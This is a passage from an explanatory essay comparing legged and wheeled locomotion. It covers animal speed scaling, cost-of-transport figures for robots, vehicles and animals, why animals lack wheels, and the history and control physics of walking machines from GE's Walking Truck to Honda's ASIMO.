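The second explanation seems stronger, mainly because it has fewer fitted numbers. Hirt's curve has four, while Labonte and colleagues took muscle properties from earlier measurements and fitted only one number, a factor of 8.1 between the speed gained in one contraction and the top speed reached over many steps. They could also check this factor against their estimate that a runner keeps about 88.5 per cent of its speed from one step to the next, which implies a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.885), or 8.7. The runner has to make up the lost speed at each step, whereas a rolling wheel has no comparable loss.

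Both explanations, however, depend on the same kind of speed data, much of which is poor. Only 33 of the 622 data points in Hirt's collection come from field studies, and 404 come from earlier compilations. The collection includes a cheetah at 120 km/h, well above any reliably timed run, and a horse at a doubtful 88 km/h. *Why are the fastest runners of intermediate size?* also raises the possibility that the largest animals are slow partly because they have little need to flee from predators. Elephants are certainly slow, but the exact body size at which speed peaks is uncertain.

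Sharp's cheetah, at 103 km/h, ran about 1.7 times as fast as the curve predicts for 50 kg. The curve describes the average speed of animals of a given mass, many of which do not depend on sprinting. Hirt and colleagues suggest that species lie above it where predators and prey have driven each other to run faster. The blackbuck, an Indian antelope of similar weight, is listed at 95 to 105 km/h. The cheetah's long stride also helps. For a 70 kg person, the curve predicts 63 km/h, well above even Usain Bolt's peak of about 44 km/h.

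Sustained speed is also highest in medium-sized animals. *The travel speeds of large animals are limited by their heat-dissipation capacities* attributes this to large bodies producing more heat on long journeys than they can easily shed. Trains don't have any of these limits because their motors draw power continuously from a wire or fuel tank and their weight rests on the axles, so a train weighing hundreds of tonnes can travel at 300 km/h.

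### Speed relative to leg length

A dachshund running beside its walking owner works much harder than the owner does at the same speed. The Froude number, v²/(gL), allows for this by relating speed v to leg length L and gravitational acceleration g. A person with 0.9-metre legs walking at 1.4 m/s has a Froude number of 1.4² ÷ (9.81 × 0.9), or 0.22.

In walking, the body moves along an arc around the foot, and gravity has to provide the downward acceleration v²/L that keeps it on that arc. At a Froude number of 1, the required acceleration equals g, and at any higher speed the foot would leave the ground. For this person the limit is 3 m/s, although people usually start running at about 2 m/s.

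Above 1, the Froude number no longer marks a physical limit, but it still helps in comparing runners of different sizes. BP2 reached 21.4 on legs that hold it only 55 centimetres high, while Bolt's peak speed would give about 17, assuming 0.9-metre legs. Labonte and colleagues argue that the number cannot predict running speed, because a runner does not convert height into speed as a walker does. They define it as the square root of the version used here, so their values must be squared before comparison.

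### Measuring the cost of transport

The cost of transport is the power a body uses divided by its weight times its speed, P/(mgv). It has no unit. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, measured it for ANYmal D, a commercial four-legged robot from Switzerland, by walking it round a 400-metre running track. The robot weighs 52.8 kg, and it used an average of 556 watts at 0.85 m/s. Its cost of transport was therefore

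556 ÷ (52.8 × 9.81 × 0.85) ≈ 1.26

which agrees with the published 1.27, apart from rounding. Each metre took slightly more energy than lifting the robot straight up by a metre would in theory require.

The Italian aircraft designer Giuseppe Gabrielli and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán made the founding comparison of vehicles in *What Price Speed?* (1950). They divided each vehicle's maximum power by its weight and top speed. Some vehicles did better than others in their class, but none fell below a minimum that rose with speed. In 1975 the American zoologist Vance Tucker made the best-known comparison that includes animals, based on the energy they actually use. He concluded that walking and running are extremely inefficient, and that birds, fish and bicyclists do much better. Robot builders still add their machines to his graph, as the designers of the walking robot *TITAN-XIII*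 did.

The two methods can give very different results for the same vehicle. For a 1,500 kg car with a 100-kilowatt engine and a top speed of 50 m/s, Gabrielli and von Kármán's method gives 0.14. At a steady 30 m/s, the car needs only about 15 kilowatts from the engine, which gives 0.03 by the other method. Counting the energy in the fuel instead would raise the second figure to about 0.1, because the engine loses most of the fuel's energy as heat.

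A comparison is therefore fair only if it is clear which energy is being counted. Total figures include all the energy drawn from the battery, fuel or food, while mechanical figures include only the work delivered to the wheels, pedals or joints. The table gives total figures unless otherwise noted.

The values for trains, cars and bicycles are estimates from round numbers. They assume a 400-tonne electric train that uses 20 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, a 1,800 kg electric car that uses 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, and a 1,500 kg petrol car that burns six litres per 100 kilometres. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 80 kg and travel at 5.5 m/s on 75 watts at the pedals. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of food energy into work, so pedalling uses about 300 watts, and the 80 watts the body would use at rest bring the total to about 380.

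For the horse, the table uses an equation that C. Richard Taylor and colleagues fitted in 1982 to the oxygen consumption of running birds and mammals. The energy used, in joules per kilogram per metre, is 10.7 m^−0.316 + 6.03 m^−0.303/v, where m is body mass in kilograms and v is speed in metres per second. Dividing by 9.81 gives the cost of transport. For a 30 kg dog running at 3 m/s, the result is 0.45, close to the 0.48 that Bjelonic and colleagues cite for real dogs.

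| Mover | Cost of transport | Energy counted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric train, 400 tonnes | 0.02 | Total, electricity | Estimate |
| Cyclist with bicycle | 0.02 | Mechanical only, at the pedals | Estimate |
| Electric car | 0.04 | Total, battery | Estimate |
| Raibo2 at 3 m/s | 0.05 | Mechanical only | Calculated from losses in Hwangbo and colleagues |
| Cyclist with bicycle | 0.09 | Total, food | Estimate |
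| Petrol car | 0.13 | Total, fuel | Estimate |
| Horse, 500 kg, trotting at 3.5 m/s | 0.18 | Total, food | Taylor's equation |
| Raibo2, marathon | 0.25 | Total, battery | Measured (Hwangbo and colleagues) |
| Human, walking | 0.37 | Total, food | Benchmark in Hwangbo and colleagues |
| Dog, 30 kg | 0.48 | Total, food | Cited by Bjelonic and colleagues |
| Tytan, research robot | 0.97 | Total, battery | Measured (Bjelonic and colleagues) |
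| ANYmal D | 1.27 | Total, battery | Measured (Bjelonic and colleagues) |
| ANYmal C | 1.86 | Total, battery | Earlier test, cited by Bjelonic and colleagues |

All the wheeled vehicles in the table do better than the legged movers on total energy, even though most of the vehicles travel much faster. Cycling shows this most clearly because it uses the same muscles as walking. The figure falls from 0.37 for walking to about 0.09 for cycling, at roughly four times the speed. A bicycle carries the rider's weight on its saddle and wheels, so the legs don't have to hold the body up or catch it at every step.

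By Taylor's equation, a horse uses less than half as much energy per kilogram as a dog to run the same distance, so a horse is a poor comparison for a small robot. For an animal with Raibo2's weight and marathon speed, the equation gives a cost of transport of 0.40.

### Where a legged robot's energy goes

Walking accounts for less than half of ANYmal D's energy use. To break down the robot's cost of transport of 1.27, Bjelonic and colleagues also drained its battery while it stood idle on the ground and while it hung from a crane with its motor drives switched on. Computers and sensors accounted for 0.50, the motor drives for 0.24 and locomotion for the remaining 0.53. The computers, sensors and motor drives draw the same power at any speed, so they use more energy per metre when the robot moves slowly. If ANYmal D could walk twice as fast with locomotion still contributing 0.53, the total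 would fall to about 0.90.

The older ANYmal C had an energy cost of about 1.12 for locomotion alone. Bjelonic and colleagues trained the newer robot's controller in a more accurate simulation and penalised energy losses, and the robot learned to walk with straighter knees. They attribute the 32 per cent fall in total energy cost to this training. However, they compared two versions of the robot at different air temperatures, so the controller may not explain the whole reduction. Tytan has lighter legs and more efficient motors, but it cannot fully straighten its knees, and its locomotion energy cost was only 11 per cent lower than ANYmal D's.

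Raibo2 shows how far careful design can reduce the total. In November 2024 it ran the Sangju Marathon in South Korea in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on a single battery charge. The Korea Times (2024) reported KAIST's claim that no four-legged robot had finished a full marathon before. The course was mostly asphalt, with 286 metres of climbing and short slopes of up to 18 degrees. The robot used 1,280 watt-hours, or 63 per cent of its battery, for an average power of just under 300 watts and a cost of transport of 0.248. The often-quoted range of 67 kilometres is an extrapolation from that run.

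The hills take less energy than one might expect because the motors can work as generators. Hwangbo and colleagues measured about 100 watts of extra mechanical load on a seven-degree climb and recovered a similar amount going down the same slope. A runner's leg muscles also absorb energy on the way down, but the body cannot turn it back into fuel.

On level ground at 3 m/s, Raibo2 reached its lowest cost of transport, 0.237, and drew 300 watts. The motors lost 41 per cent of this power, nearly all as heat in their windings, and the circuits that drive them lost another 27 per cent. Computers and other equipment used 10 per cent. Mechanical losses took 23 per cent, mostly through gear friction. These losses include 6.4 per cent from the feet hitting the ground, although one passage of the paper gives 8.4, which does not fit the paper's total.

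Those mechanical losses amount to a cost of transport of just over 0.05. Rolling resistance is about 0.01 for a car tyre on asphalt and 0.002 or less for a steel wheel on a rail. Better electronics can close much of the gap with wheels but not all of it, because even with perfect motors and no computer on board, Raibo2 would need about five times as much energy for its weight as a car tyre loses in rolling.

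Hwangbo and colleagues present Raibo2 as the first four-legged robot to beat the human figure of 0.37. The claim is correct if battery energy and food energy count equally. If the battery were charged from a gas power station that turned half its fuel energy into electricity, counting that fuel would raise the robot's figure to about 0.5, above the human's. But then the energy used to grow and transport the runner's food would have to count too.

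## Why no animal has wheels, and what roads contribute

A cyclist uses about a quarter of the energy a walker needs to cover the same distance, yet no animal has evolved wheels. Some animals roll, but they turn the whole body over, whereas a wheel turns on an axle while the body it carries stays level. Only microbes propel themselves with a part that spins freely. Eyes and wings have each evolved several times, so biologists have long asked why wheels have not.

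One explanation for why no animal has wheels is that they cannot evolve. Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, thought that wheels work well but that the inherited structure of animals rules them out, and the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued similarly. Another explanation is that an animal would gain little from wheels without roads. Michael LaBarbera, an anatomist at the University of Chicago, made this case in *Why the Wheels Won't Go* (1983). Jared Diamond, an American physiologist, raised points in support of both explanations.

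### Can evolution build a wheel?

A knee swings back and forth through a limited angle, so blood vessels, nerves and muscles can cross it. A wheel has to keep turning the same way, which would twist anything that joined it to the body. In *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels*, Wolchover quotes Dawkins on the problem of supplying a wheel with blood vessels that "don't tie themselves in knots". Muscles would be just as hard to arrange, because a muscle pulls two attached parts towards each other and so could turn a wheel only through a crank, as a cyclist's legs do.

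Without blood vessels, oxygen would have to diffuse across the joint, and diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. Oxygen crosses a thousandth of a millimetre of water in less than a thousandth of a second but takes about seven hours to cross a centimetre, so living tissue in a wheel of any useful size would die.

A wheel would not have to be living tissue, however. It could be made of keratin, the dead material that makes up most of hooves and horns and needs no blood. But a detached wheel could not replace worn material, as a hoof does by growing from living tissue at its base. Some clams and snails have a loose rotating part, a protein rod in the gut. Tiny hairs turn the rod while it dissolves and releases digestive enzymes, and the animal keeps adding to it. The rod carries no load, but it shows that animal tissue can make a separate part and turn it.

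It may even be possible to supply a living wheel. An essay in Science Musings (1993) points out that electric motors pass current to a spinning rotor through sliding contacts, and that some chemical reactors pump lubricant through seals into a turning axle. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *The Straight Dope* describes a trick in which a ribbon joins a table to the underside of a compact disc. A person can keep the disc turning without twisting the ribbon by moving the disc in a circle round the ribbon and turning it twice per circuit. On a wheel, though, the ribbon would get in the way, because it has to drape over the edge that the wheel runs on.

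A more serious obstacle is that a half-built wheel is useless. Natural selection builds complex organs in small steps, and a step that harms the animal will not usually spread. Dawkins compared the wheel to a mountain peak on the far side of a deep valley. A shoulder joint can turn most of the way round and still work well. If it lost muscles and blood vessels so that it could turn farther, the animal would be lame long before the joint worked as a wheel.

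The bacterial flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped filament, shows that evolution can sometimes cross such a valley. A ring of proteins in the cell membrane, powered by a flow of protons, spins the filament and can drive a bacterium at up to 60 body lengths per second. Parts of the flagellum seem to come from older structures with other uses, perhaps including one that injected toxins into other cells. The archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, evolved a rotating filament separately. Rotating propellers have therefore evolved at least twice, from parts that already had other uses.

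Bacteria can rotate a flagellum, but this does not show that a large animal could do the same. A bacterium is small enough for diffusion to supply all of it with nutrients, and the flagellum's filament is protein that needs none. At that size, water is also so viscous that turning a corkscrew works better than flapping. A fish does better with a fin, since a flexible fin or wing can be 96 to 98 per cent efficient, compared with about 60 per cent for a typical ship's propeller. The flagellum is therefore compatible with both explanations.

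### Would wheels pay without roads?

*Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean from the Pacific coast of Panama, has legs too short for walking on land. When waves throw it onto a beach, it travels by somersaulting backward, and its curled body rolls along the hard, smooth sand for nearly half of each somersault, according to Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature*. Diamond noted that most rolling in nature, including that of tumbleweeds and dung beetles' balls, happens on open, hard-packed ground. LaBarbera claimed that organisms have evolved rotation wherever it is a feasible way to travel.

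The lack of smooth ground can't be the only reason no animal has wheels. If it were, wheels might have evolved on salt flats or hard desert plains, where some animals spend their whole lives. Leafcutter ants even clear roads through the litter on the forest floor, but they walk along them. The crustacean avoids the problem of the axle by turning its whole body into the wheel. Animals must therefore lack wheels partly because wheels are hard to build, although most animals would have little use for them anyway.

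Legs also make it easier to change direction. Walker (1991), in *Why legs and not wheels*, attributes this to opposed sets of muscles, which let an animal steer immediately in response to its surroundings. A cheetah could intercept an impala much more easily if the impala had wheels instead of legs.

### The force needed to climb a step

In *Why Don't Animals Have Wheels*, McCourt (1988) summarises LaBarbera's argument as the claim that natural ground is vastly different from a true road.

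Suppose a rigid wheel of radius r carries a load W and stands against a step of height h, while a horizontal force F pushes its axle forwards. Just as the wheel begins to lift, it stops pressing on the ground and pivots on the edge of the step. The axle is r − h higher than this edge, so the push has a turning effect of F(r − h). The load acts straight down through the axle, at a horizontal distance d from the edge. Since the edge is a distance r from the axle, Pythagoras' theorem gives

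d = √(r² − (r − h)²) = √(2rh − h²)

The wheel starts to climb when the turning effect of the push equals that of the load, so F(r − h) = Wd, and

F = W√(2rh − h²)/(r − h)

For a wheel with a radius of 0.3 metres and a step of 0.1 metres, the square root is 0.224 and r − h is 0.2, so the force is about 1.1W, which is more than it takes to lift the wheel straight up. Rolling the same wheel along smooth asphalt takes about 0.01W.

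| Height of step, for a wheel of radius 30 cm | Horizontal push needed |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.26 W |
| 5 cm | 0.66 W |
| 10 cm | 1.1 W |
| 18 cm (an ordinary stair) | 2.3 W |
| 25 cm | 5.9 W |
| 29 cm | 30 W |
| 30 cm | No force is enough |

As the step height h approaches the wheel radius r, the square root approaches r while r − h shrinks to zero, so the force needed to climb the step grows without limit. When the step is as high as the axle, a horizontal push only presses the wheel against the step.

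A motor can turn the wheel so that it pulls itself up, if the tyre has enough grip. Without a push from other wheels, the coefficient of friction between the tyre and the edge must be at least F/W. For rubber on dry concrete it is about 0.8 to 1, which is enough for a step of 7 to 9 centimetres. A real car can climb higher steps because its other wheels push, its tyres deform slightly and its speed carries it upwards.

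Only the ratio of bump height h to wheel radius r matters, so a given bump impedes a small wheel more than a large one. A pebble one centimetre high barely affects a car, but it would stop a mouse on wheels of one centimetre radius. Small bumps are also far more common than large ones on natural ground, as the work of the vehicle engineer Mieczysław Bekker implies. Since most animals are small, this is a good reason to think few would benefit from wheels.

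A foot avoids the problem by coming down on top of the step. In *Legged Robots* (1986), Marc Raibert, an American roboticist who later founded Boston Dynamics, observed that legs can use the rungs of a ladder, but a wheel cannot get past the spaces between them. A walker can choose the best footholds within reach and step over bad ground that a wheel would have to cross.

### Sinking into soft ground

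On soft ground, a wheel makes its own step. It sinks, and then has to keep climbing out of its own rut as it presses down the soil in front. Liston (1963), in *Requirements for Increased Ground Mobility*, a paper from the US Army's Tank-Automotive Command, explains how Bekker calculated the depth of the rut. The tester presses plates of at least two sizes into the soil and fits the results to the equation

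p = (k₁/b + k₂) zⁿ

where p is the pressure, z is the depth and b is the radius of a round plate or the shorter side of a rectangular one. The numbers k₁, k₂ and n describe the soil. Most of the resistance to a wheel comes from the work of pressing the soil down. If n is 1, the work needed for each metre of rut grows with the square of its depth, so a wheel that sinks twice as far is about four times as hard to move. Diamond put rolling resistance on medium to hard soil at five to eight times the value on concrete, and on sand at ten to fifteen times.

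The soil must also withstand the backward push of the wheel. Its maximum strength against sliding is c + p tan φ, where c measures how well the soil sticks together and φ is its angle of internal friction. If resistance exceeds the push the soil can bear, the wheel spins and digs itself in. Liston describes field tests in sand in which every wheeled vehicle did much worse than predicted, mostly because the wheels sank deeper than expected. The equations left out the extra sinking that a slipping wheel causes. Feet also sink, but they leave separate holes, so they compress much less soil than a wheel making a continuous rut.

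### How much land can vehicles reach?

Roboticists often justify work on legs by claiming that wheeled and tracked vehicles can reach only about half of the Earth's land. The claim goes back at least to Raibert's 1986 article, which gives no source for it. Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues later changed the figure to "less than half" in *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*. Robotic Technology Inc. puts it at 30 per cent for wheeled military vehicles and 50 per cent for tracked ones.

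Raibert may have taken the figure from an older military estimate, but the US Army could hardly have produced a reliable one in the early 1960s. Shotter and Brown's *Vehicle Cross-Country Mobility* (1961) found that research on measuring mobility in soft soil was not yet ready for practical use. Two years later, Liston wrote that the Army did not fully know the terrain its vehicles would face, and that engineers disagreed on how to measure off-road performance.

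Military engineers later calculated how much of a particular region, such as the central highlands of West Germany, a given vehicle would get stuck in, with separate figures for dry, wet and snowy conditions. A field that a lorry can cross in August may stop it in November, so a single figure for the whole world means little without a specified vehicle and weather. "About half" is a plausible guess by people who knew vehicles well rather than a measurement.

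The data on roads are better. *These Are the Most Valuable Roadless Areas Left on Earth* (Mason, 2016) reports a study that found up to 80 per cent of the land surface to be roadless. Roads cut this land into about 600,000 pieces, half of them smaller than a square kilometre, according to Mongabay's *Roads divide planet into 600,000 mostly small, unprotected fragments* (2016). But the 80 per cent figure does not support Raibert's claim, because a lorry can drive across a dry plain without a road.

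### When camels replaced carts

People in the Middle East once gave up wheels almost entirely. Richard Bulliet, a historian at Columbia University, dates this change to between about 200 and 500 AD, and in most areas wheeled vehicles did not return until after 1800. Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels* reports his explanation that camels moved goods more cheaply. They were stronger than oxen, ate desert plants that cost nothing, and needed fewer people to manage them. In Gould's version, retold by the University of Houston's Engines of Our Ingenuity, one boy could manage six camels, while a cart needed a driver and several oxen.

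Gould linked the change to the end of Roman rule and the decay of Roman roads, but the dates do not fit well. The eastern Roman Empire still governed Syria and Egypt in 500 AD, and Bulliet says the carts had already gone by then. In an extract from his book *The Camel and the Wheel* on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2021), Bulliet treats roads as one of the things that the camel changed. That order makes sense, since a town whose goods arrive by camel has little reason to pay for roads fit for carts.

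The change was also less complete than it sounds. The historian George Basalla, quoted in No Tech Magazine, wrote that pack animals had always carried a large share of goods in the Near East. In Central Asia, camels dominated the caravan trade, but farming districts kept their carts. Bulliet adds in *Camels and Deserts* that attempts to use camels elsewhere failed because the animals depend on free desert grazing and on nomads to look after them.

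The history therefore shows that transport on legs can cost less than transport on wheels, even where people know how to build wheeled vehicles. It is weaker evidence about the effect of roads, because cheap fodder and labour also favoured the camel. It also doesn't show how camels would have compared with lorries.

### Tracks, larger tyres and wheels that step

Engineers have tried several ways to keep the advantages of a wheel on rough ground. The simplest is to make the wheel bigger. Doubling its radius to 60 centimetres cuts the force needed to climb a 10-centimetre step from 1.1 to 0.66 times the weight on the wheel, but the vehicle becomes taller and heavier.

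A tracked vehicle lays a short road in front of itself and picks it up again behind. The track spreads the weight over a larger area, so the vehicle sinks less and can bridge gaps that would trap a wheel. Shotter and Brown judged a tank and a tracked personnel carrier to be the most mobile major vehicles in an American division, and they wanted supply lorries to match them. However, a tracked military vehicle can cost twice as much as a wheeled one and need major repairs nearly five times as often.

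Another approach is to remove most of the rim. Whegs, a family of robots from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, have spokes that turn like a wheel but end in feet. A spoke can reach over the edge of a step and pull the robot up, even when the step is higher than the axle. The ride is rough because the axle rises and falls as the spokes turn. With three rigid spokes 30 centimetres long, it would drop from 30 centimetres above the ground to 15 each time the weight passed from one spoke to the next.

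RHex, a six-legged robot, has curved legs that rotate in full circles. Breaking Defense reports that the US Army bought four for Afghanistan, where they climbed in and out of ditches and culverts that wheeled bomb-disposal robots could not enter. This is good evidence that the design meets a real need, but not of how fast or how far the robot can travel.

Robots with powered wheels at the ends of jointed legs can roll on smooth ground and step where rolling fails. NASA's ATHLETE, a six-legged vehicle for carrying cargo on the Moon, was an early example. Its wheels could be fairly small, because it could step out of holes it could not roll out of. Engineers in Zurich have fitted wheels to the four-legged ANYmal, which can roll along a pavement and climb stairs. But each wheel and its motor add weight at the end of the leg, where it takes the most torque to swing.

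These hybrids reduce the trade-off between wheels and legs but do not remove it. They still roll best on levelled ground, and when they step, they must balance and choose footholds like any other walking machine.

### The road is part of the machine

A road removes most of the steps and soft patches that stop a wheel, so h in the formula falls almost to zero, and so does the force. Trevithick's locomotive failed because it kept breaking its track, so later engineers had to improve the vehicle and the ground together.

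They put far less work into crossing unprepared ground. In 1961 Shotter and Brown complained that the car industry had spent 50 years on speed, capacity and comfort on highways, while armies still needed to cross open country. Liston made a similar point by comparing how far armies travelled in a day. Caesar's legions covered about 12 miles, he wrote, and so did General Patton's army as it crossed France in 1944, because its vehicles kept running short of fuel and supplies. Liston admitted that he had picked the examples to suit his argument, but they do show how much a fast vehicle depends on deliveries of fuel and supplies.

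If the wheel's advantage depends on the road, so do the speed records in the earlier tables. They show how fast a machine can go on ground that people have prepared, but they are poor evidence of how well it can cross a hillside. This difference in task may or may not be enough to explain why machines with legs took so much longer.

A comparison of wheels with legs also has to count the work that goes into roads. The map used in the roadless-areas study included 36 million kilometres of roads. If they average eight metres in width, they cover about 290,000 square kilometres, or 0.2 per cent of the Earth's land. People had to clear, surface and drain that land, and they have to keep repairing the roads. The cost of transport for a car or train leaves this work out. The omission hardly matters for a busy motorway, where the work is spread over millions of journeys, but building a road for one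 delivery to a mountain hut would take far more work than the trip itself.

A forestry company that cannot drive to a stand of trees usually bulldozes a track to it. For most of the twentieth century that was the sensible choice, because the company could not buy a machine that could walk there.

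## Why walking machines failed on rough ground for decades

Foresters once tested a six-legged walking machine from Ohio State University as a carrier for tree-felling equipment (Stuart, Aust and colleagues, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Suspension Vehicle*). It weighed about three tonnes and had reached only 3.6 km/h, slower than most people walk. According to the Ohio State University Archives, it cost $5 million and followed 20 years of research. Walking machines stayed this slow partly because balance is hard to control and partly because of their leg motors.

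### What a controller has to do

A typical four-legged robot has 12 motors, three in each leg, but it takes 18 numbers to describe its position. Twelve are joint angles, three give the location of the body and three give its tilt and heading. No motor acts directly on the last six. The robot can move its body only by pushing on the ground, so its acceleration a depends on the forces f at its feet:

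m a = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + m g

Here m is the robot's mass and g is gravity, which points downwards. Each foot's force must also meet two conditions:

upward part of f ≥ 0

sideways part of f ≤ μ × upward part of f

A foot can push on the ground but not pull on it, and it slips if it pushes sideways too hard for the available friction. A foot in the air exerts no force on the ground, so the control problem changes every time a foot lands or lifts off, and four feet allow 16 combinations of contact. The controller also needs the height, slope and grip of the ground before each foot lands, but on a hillside it can only estimate them.

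### How a late footfall becomes a fall

The simplest model of balance in walking treats the body as a weight at a constant height h above a single supporting point, the foot. When the body is a distance x ahead of the foot, gravity accelerates it forward at (g/h)x, so the acceleration increases as the body moves farther ahead.

What matters for the next step is the capture point, the place where a foot would have to land to bring the body to rest directly above it. It lies ahead of the supporting foot by

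ξ = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h)

and v is the forward speed. While the foot stays in place, ξ grows in proportion to e^(ωt), where t is time.

A person-sized robot with h = 0.9 metres has an ω of 3.3 per second. If it walks steadily at two half-metre steps a second, the capture point is 12 cm ahead of each foot when that foot lands and 62 cm ahead of it half a second later. The next foot then lands 50 cm farther on, so the capture point is again 12 cm ahead of the foot that just landed.

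If the ground is two centimetres lower than expected, a foot coming down at 1 m/s lands a fiftieth of a second late. Even if the foot lands in the right place, the capture point has moved 4 cm too far by then, and each step multiplies the error by e^(3.3 × 0.5), or 5.2. The error is 22 cm after one step and more than a metre after two, which is farther than the robot can reach with its leg.

The controller can correct the error by moving the next foot 4 cm if it reacts at once, or 22 cm if it reacts one step later. On a flat floor there is always somewhere to put that foot, but on a boulder field the correct spot may be a gap.

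### A human driver

Nineteenth-century inventors built walking mechanisms from rods and pivots that moved the feet in a fixed pattern. By the late 1950s, Raibert writes, engineers had realised that a useful machine would need to be controlled, because a fixed pattern cannot suit uneven ground. Ralph Mosher, an engineer at General Electric, had a human driver control the machine.

The US Army wanted a vehicle that could carry half a ton through dense vegetation and step over fallen trees (Kellner and Keller, 2020, *AT-AT Boy! GE's Walking Truck From The 1960s*). Mosher's hydraulic walking truck stood 3.4 metres high and weighed about 1,400 kg. Each of the driver's arms and legs controlled one leg of the truck, and the controls pushed back when a leg met an obstacle. After about 20 hours of training, Mosher could walk it at 8 km/h, climb a stack of railway sleepers and push a stuck jeep out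 of the mud. In *Exploring the Potential of a Quadruped*, Mosher (1969) claimed that the tests had proved walking machines feasible.

Drivers could operate General Electric's Walking Truck only for short periods. A hobbyist's web page, *GE Walking Truck 1968* (2012), says that they tired after about 15 minutes because they had to coordinate four legs without a computer. Balance was probably not the main difficulty. In an earlier experiment, General Electric put 86 people on a six-metre inverted pendulum that followed the movements of their ankles and hips. All of them learned to balance it within 15 minutes, and most needed only two or three. Kellner and Keller add that the truck's sensitive hydraulic controls made it impractical for long use in the field, and General Electric shelved it.

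### Six legs and static stability

In 1977, Robert McGhee's group at Ohio State University built a hexapod, or six-legged machine, with 18 electric motors. A computer timed the leg movements so that the machine was always statically stable. The hexapod could turn, walk sideways and cross simple obstacles, but it covered only several yards a minute.

In Japan, Shigeo Hirose built a four-legged machine about a metre long that climbed stairs using a few simple rules. If a foot touched something as it moved forward, the leg moved back a little, lifted a little and moved forward again.

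A statically stable machine can pause after any movement, so a small error does not grow into a fall. But it must move slowly, because braking has the same effect as shifting its weight forward. For a vehicle with its centre of mass 1.5 metres above the ground, braking at 2 m/s² is equivalent to a shift of 1.5 × 2 ÷ 9.81, or 0.31 metres, which may be enough to tip it over its front feet.

With the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle, the machine the foresters tested, McGhee tried to take this approach outdoors. He and Kenneth Waldron, a mechanical engineer, began the project in 1981 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. An operator steered with a joystick while a scanner measured the ground ahead and on-board computers placed the feet. Before each step, the computers checked whether the vehicle would stay stable and cancelled the step if not.

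Holderith (2020), in *The US Army Spent Millions Developing Giant, Six-Legged Walking Trucks*, reports that the six-legged vehicle had a top speed of 13 km/h and a jarring ride. The forestry trials are better evidence of its performance, and in them it reached less than half of its 7.5 km/h design speed. Holderith also says it could cross trenches 23 feet wide, but it was only 17 feet long, so the archives' figure of nine feet is more plausible.

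The Adaptive Suspension Vehicle could carry 220 kg, about 8 per cent of its own weight, while a mule can carry roughly 20 per cent. DARPA began to lose interest after difficulties in cold-weather tests, and the programme ended in 1990.

### Machines that could not stand still

Raibert started with a machine that had only one leg, so it had to keep hopping to stay upright. He divided its control into three parts. One set the thrust of the leg to regulate the height of each hop, and another turned the hip while the foot was on the ground to keep the body level. The third controlled speed through the position of the foot at landing. In symbols, the foot lands ahead of the hip by

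vT/2 + k(v − v₀)

where v is the measured speed, v₀ is the desired speed, T is the time the foot stays on the ground, and k is a constant chosen by the engineer. At a steady 2 m/s with a contact time of 0.2 seconds, the foot lands 20 cm ahead. The body then spends half of the contact behind the foot and half in front of it, so braking and pushing cancel out. If the machine is going too fast, the second term puts the foot farther forward and slows it down. Because the controller measures the speed again on every hop, it can correct an error before it grows.

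The first hopper could move only in a vertical plane, and it reached 4.2 km/h. In 1983 a second one hopped freely around the laboratory at 7 to 8 km/h. The same control rules worked for a two-legged machine that used its legs in turn, and for a four-legged machine that trotted, with each diagonal pair of legs acting as one.

*Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals* (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995) lists later results, including a two-legged machine that climbed a short stairway in 1988 and ran at 21 km/h in 1989. A biped that could move in all directions also did somersaults, landing seven out of ten on its best day. It kept adjusting its legs in the air to be ready to land early or late.

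These machines showed that simple calculations are enough to balance a running body, but not that a legged vehicle could cross a hillside. The fastest biped did not have to balance sideways, and a laboratory computer controlled the machines. In 1986 Raibert wrote that engineers still had to work out, among other things, how to find good footholds and plan a sequence of them.

### Honda's humanoids and the zero-moment point

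Another line of research kept the feet flat on the ground but allowed the body to move faster than static stability permits. *Dynamic Walking* (2020) describes the older rule as very restrictive, and traces how engineers replaced it with one based on the zero-moment point. This is the point on the ground where the combined force on the feet acts without tending to tip the robot forwards or sideways. For a body at constant height h, its position is

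x₀ = x − (h/g)a

where x is the position of the centre of mass and a is its forward acceleration. In a robot that is standing still, the zero-moment point is directly below the centre of mass. If a robot with h = 0.7 metres accelerates forwards at 1 m/s², the point moves back by 7 cm. The supporting foot stays flat as long as the point remains within its outline, and starts to tip when the point reaches the edge.

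Honda used this principle in its 1996 humanoid, P2, and in P2's better-known successor, ASIMO. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes P2 as the first self-contained two-legged robot to walk while controlled by an on-board computer. ASIMO walked at 1.6 km/h when Honda introduced it in 2000, and a 2011 version ran at 9 km/h.

The method suits an office floor. The computer plans movements that keep the zero-moment point inside the foot, and the joints follow the plan closely. Moving the pressure under a 25 cm foot can correct the 4 cm error in the earlier example, but not the 22 cm one. If a foot lands on a stone and touches the ground only at one edge, it has almost no area to use for balance. Even stairs were risky, and ASIMO fell on some during a demonstration in 2006.

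### Why gears made landing difficult

Electric motors of a convenient size spin fast but produce little torque. The 40 kg robot in the earlier example needs about 44 newton-metres at each knee just to stand on two bent legs. Ignoring friction, the motor must supply 7.3 newton-metres with a 6:1 gear ratio, but only 0.44 with 100:1. High gear ratios therefore seemed the obvious choice.

But gears also multiply the rotor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed. With a gear ratio of N, the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint. To give the joint an angular acceleration α, the motor must accelerate its rotor at Nα, which takes a torque of JNα if J is the rotor's inertia. The gears multiply that torque by N as well, so at the joint it becomes

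N × JNα = N²Jα

A motor with rotor inertia J that drives a joint through a gear ratio of N adds N²J to the joint's effective inertia. A ratio of 100:1 multiplies the rotor's inertia by 10,000, and a ratio of 6:1 multiplies it by 36.

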